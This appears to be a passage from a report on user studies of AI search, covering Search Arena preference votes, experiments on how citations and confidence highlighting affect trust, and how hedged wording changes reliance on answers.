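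The choice of measure also matters, because average precision rewards a system for finding every relevant document, while someone who needs only one can stop at the first. *The Psychophysics of Search* (Scholer, 2012) describes a study in which 37 people looked for one useful document and only the quality of the first result varied. The median time was 90 seconds when the first result was irrelevant and 71 seconds when it was highly relevant. A relevant first result saved only about three seconds for people with looser standards, who often accepted documents that TREC's assessors had rejected.

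People can also make up for a poor search system. Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues (2010), in *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?*, describe an experiment in which 36 people used a normal search engine and a version whose results started at rank 300. They were about equally successful with both because they entered more queries in the worse one.

Readers of an AI answer may find it harder to compensate for poor results than people searching through a list of links. The titles in a poor list often show that the search went wrong, so the searcher tries again. When a fluent paragraph contains a false date, nothing in it signals the error, and the reader may have no reason to look further.

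### Votes in Search Arena

Researchers can ask people which of two results they prefer instead of timing them. Sanderson and colleagues showed pairs of ranked lists to 296 paid online workers, who preferred the list with the higher nDCG score in 65% of pairs and the other list in 27%. The researchers cautioned that these preferences do not show whether people would be more satisfied or complete their tasks better.

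*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach for AI answers. From March 18 to May 8, 2025, visitors to a public website typed their own questions, saw answers from two unnamed models side by side, and could vote for the one they preferred. The researchers collected 12,652 votes on 13 models. Only 19% of the questions were simple requests for facts. The rest asked for things like analysis, recommendations or explanations.

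To see which features went with winning, the researchers fitted a standard model of paired choices. For answers A and B,

log(P / (1 − P)) = (s_A − s_B) + β × (x_A − x_B)

P is the probability that the user prefers A, and s is the general strength of the model that wrote each answer. The last term compares a feature x of the two answers, such as the number of citations, on a normalised scale. If β is positive, users tend to prefer answers with more of that feature.

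| Feature | β |
|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.33 |
| Number of citations | 0.21 |
| Claims whose cited page supports them | 0.29 |
| Claims whose cited page is irrelevant | 0.27 |
| Claims whose cited page contradicts them | Not significant |

With a β of either 0.27 or 0.29, an answer that is one unit higher on the scale wins about 57% of votes against an otherwise equal answer. Irrelevant citations were therefore associated with winning almost as strongly as good ones.

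This doesn't prove that irrelevant links attract votes, because the analysis is correlational and an answer with more citations may also cover more ground. A language model assigned the support labels in a sample of about 800 conversations. Its "irrelevant" label included citations to pages on a related subject and citations for claims that went slightly beyond their source, which some readers might still find useful. But if most voters had opened the links and cared about support, irrelevant citations should have done much worse than supporting ones.

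### Why a vote is not a support judgment

Suppose a user asks about the Fenwell footbridge and votes between two answers. The first says "It opened in 1931" and links to the council's page. The second gives three paragraphs of local history with six links, and it gives the wrong year, 1913. A user who wanted the history may prefer the second answer. The vote is good evidence of that preference, but it doesn't show whether any of the six pages supports the sentence beside it. An assessor would have to read each page to judge that.

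A vote also only compares two answers, so one can win even if neither has any support. Miroyan and colleagues entered a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without web access in Search Arena against models that could search. It won 90 of 315 contests and tied 99, so in 60% of contests voters did not prefer the searching model's answer.

Users don't reliably vote for answers with good sources either. Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse than others, and answers that cited social media did slightly better. These preferences can be sensible. For example, a user asking about sports news rejected an answer that cited Wikipedia in favour of one that cited a news outlet with more recent information.

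Unlike assessors, voters know what they meant by the question. When three experts judged 100 of the contests, they agreed with the user's choice 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A developer who wants to know whether people find an answer useful should ask them, as the 2023 Stanford audit did.

### Links that raise trust

An experiment can separate the effect of links from that of the text by giving everyone the same text. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) did this in spring 2024 with 4,927 American adults recruited online. Each person read answers from what is now Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of six groups.

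| Group | People | What they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AI | 814 | The answer, labelled as AI-written, without links |
| Traditional search | 842 | The same text as an ordinary Google excerpt, labelled as not AI-written |
| Links | 785 | The AI answer with clickable references |
| Highlighting | 817 | The AI answer with colours marking how certain its statements were |
| Social feedback | 857 | The AI answer with an invented share of users who found it helpful |
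| Explanation | 812 | The AI answer after a short text on how AI search works |

After each answer, participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was, and said whether they would share it with a friend. On average, they trusted the text less when they believed AI had written it. This was the only main result whose significance changed in a robustness check, so it is less secure than the others.

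Adding links raised both trust and willingness to share, and faulty links raised them as much as valid ones. For seven of the nine questions, the researchers made a second version of the answer with one broken, invalid or invented reference. They didn't do this for the other two questions because Google's own references for those were already faulty. Adding links still raised trust significantly for one of these two, the question about inflation.

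The contrast between valid and faulty links was weaker than those labels suggest, because the faulty answers had only one bad link each and, on two questions, the supposedly valid answers had bad links too. Someone who opened another link in a faulty answer would have found nothing wrong. The result shows that a single bad link did not noticeably reduce the trust that links create, but it doesn't show how people respond after opening one.

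Li and Aral also recorded clicks. People in the links group clicked more and spent longer on each question than people in the plain AI group. The plain AI answers had no links to open, so the counts must include clicks on other parts of the page, and these figures can't be used to measure how often people check citations. Across the AI groups, people who trusted the answers more clicked more but spent less time on them. Li and Aral suggest this may mean they read less critically.

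### Colours that lower trust

In the highlighting group, orange marked statements that conflicted with other evidence online, and green marked statements with valid references. Some answers had both colours and others had only orange. Highlighting lowered trust and willingness to share in both cases, but more so when answers had only orange.

Li and Aral conclude that displaying confidence lowers trust whether the confidence is high or low. Their design doesn't fully support this, because no version used only green, the colour for high confidence. The orange, which marked low confidence, could have caused the entire drop in trust for answers with both colours. Participants also rated each answer as a whole, so the ratings can't show whether the two colours served their purpose of getting people to doubt the orange sentences and believe the green ones.

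Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, tested how highlighting affects decisions. They first randomly assigned people to compare products using either an ordinary search engine or a search tool based on a language model. People with the language model tool finished sooner, entered fewer but more complex queries, and were more satisfied. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the tool's information was reliable, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong.

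In a second experiment, some people saw the AI tool's responses with possibly incorrect information marked in colour. They noticed errors substantially more often and made more accurate decisions than people who saw no such warnings, while most other measures were about the same.

The two studies of highlighting are compatible because they measured different things. Trust is how much someone believes an answer, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Satisfaction is how much they liked using the system. Decision accuracy is how often their final choice is right. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Reliance is appropriate when people do neither. Lower trust is an improvement only if people mostly lose trust in wrong answers.

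### How a hedge can fail to help

Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. People accept 90% of its unhedged answers and 30% of its hedged ones. The system can hedge none of its answers, hedge 25 at random, or hedge 25 of which 15 are wrong.

| Hedges | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 18 | 80% |
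| 25, at random | 60 | 15 | 80% |
| 25, mostly on wrong answers | 66 | 9 | 88% |

Random hedges make people reject 15 more answers, 12 of which are right. People trust the system less and are no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The better-placed hedges also lower total acceptance from 90 answers to 75, but they halve the number of wrong answers people accept. A questionnaire about overall trust might give the same result for both sets of hedges.

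### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges in answers to medical questions. Their 404 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions and could use any sources they liked. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. One of these three groups saw no hedges. In another, half the answers had a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in the third, half had an impersonal one, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

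People who saw first-person hedges had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right than people who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. This difference in significance alone doesn't establish that first-person wording works better, since one result can be significant and the other not even when the true effects are equal.

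The gain in accuracy is surprising because the researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no clue to whether an answer was wrong. Someone who disagrees with a wrong yes-or-no answer must be right, and the system was right half the time, so

accuracy = ½ × (share of right answers accepted) + ½ × (share of wrong answers rejected)

If people accept 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, their accuracy is 50%. If hedges lower both rates to 65%, accuracy is still 50%. Accuracy could therefore rise only if acceptance fell more for wrong answers than for right ones. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues also attributed the gain to less overreliance on wrong answers. This most likely happened because hedges made some people think again or consult other sources.

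The benefit of hedging depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose people accept 80% of both right and wrong answers without hedges, but 75% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones with hedges. If the system is right half the time, hedges raise the share of answers people judge correctly from 50% to 60%. If it is right 90% of the time, hedges lower that share from 74% to 72%, because most of the extra answers people reject are right. The experiment is good evidence that hedges can make people more careful, but developers can't assume that random or excessive hedging would help users of a more accurate system.

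### Small differences in wording

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer to a trivia question after different opening phrases.

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

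The published percentages are all multiples of four, so there were probably about 25 responses per phrase. If so, the results for "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" differ by four responses, which could easily be chance. The gap between "I'm not sure" and "I'm pretty sure" is far too large to be chance.

People mostly ignored answers that came with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". This is a problem if those answers are often right, and "I'm not sure" was common, with chat models producing it 2,338 times in the study's data. A hedge can match a model's confidence and still mislead readers who take it to mean the model is much less confident. Testers therefore need to measure both how confident the model was when it wrote a phrase and what people do after reading it.

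The position of a hedge may matter as well as its wording. A hedge at the start of a paragraph leaves the reader to guess which claim is doubtful, while a highlight can mark a single sentence. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) examines how the level of detail at which uncertainty is shown affects whether people verify a model's answers.

### Experiments and everyday searches

Most of these participants were working on questions that were not their own. Li and Aral paid them $2.40 for a session that took a median of about 11 minutes and included background questions and ratings of nine answers. They also told participants at the start that some information might be fictitious. People in a hurry to finish may check fewer links than someone with a real medical worry, while people who have been warned about false information may check more than they would at home. The experiment can't show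 which effect is larger.

Search Arena's voters asked their own questions, which makes their behaviour more realistic in one respect. But unlike users of an ordinary AI search system, they saw two answers side by side, so a disagreement, such as 1931 in one answer and 1913 in the other, could alert them to an error.

Several of the interfaces were simulated. Li and Aral's participants read fixed answers and could not ask follow-up questions, and Kim and colleagues used a fictional search engine. Fixed answers let researchers control what people see, but people cannot make up for a bad answer by searching again, which helped them a great deal in the experiment with ranked lists.

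The answers also came from older models. Li and Aral collected theirs in January 2024, and the product comparisons date from 2023. The finding that links increase trust probably doesn't depend on the model, because everyone read the same text. The effect on decisions is more likely to change. If newer systems make fewer errors, overreliance on any one answer does less harm on average, but users who rarely see an error may also become less likely to check.

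Li and Aral point out that only search companies can run such experiments on their live products, and that these companies are unlikely to publish the results. A company could count how often users open the links in an answer, but the count would be hard to interpret by itself. A user may ignore a link because the question was trivial, because they already knew the answer, or because seeing the link was enough to convince them. To separate these cases, researchers would need to know whether the answer was right and what the user did with it.
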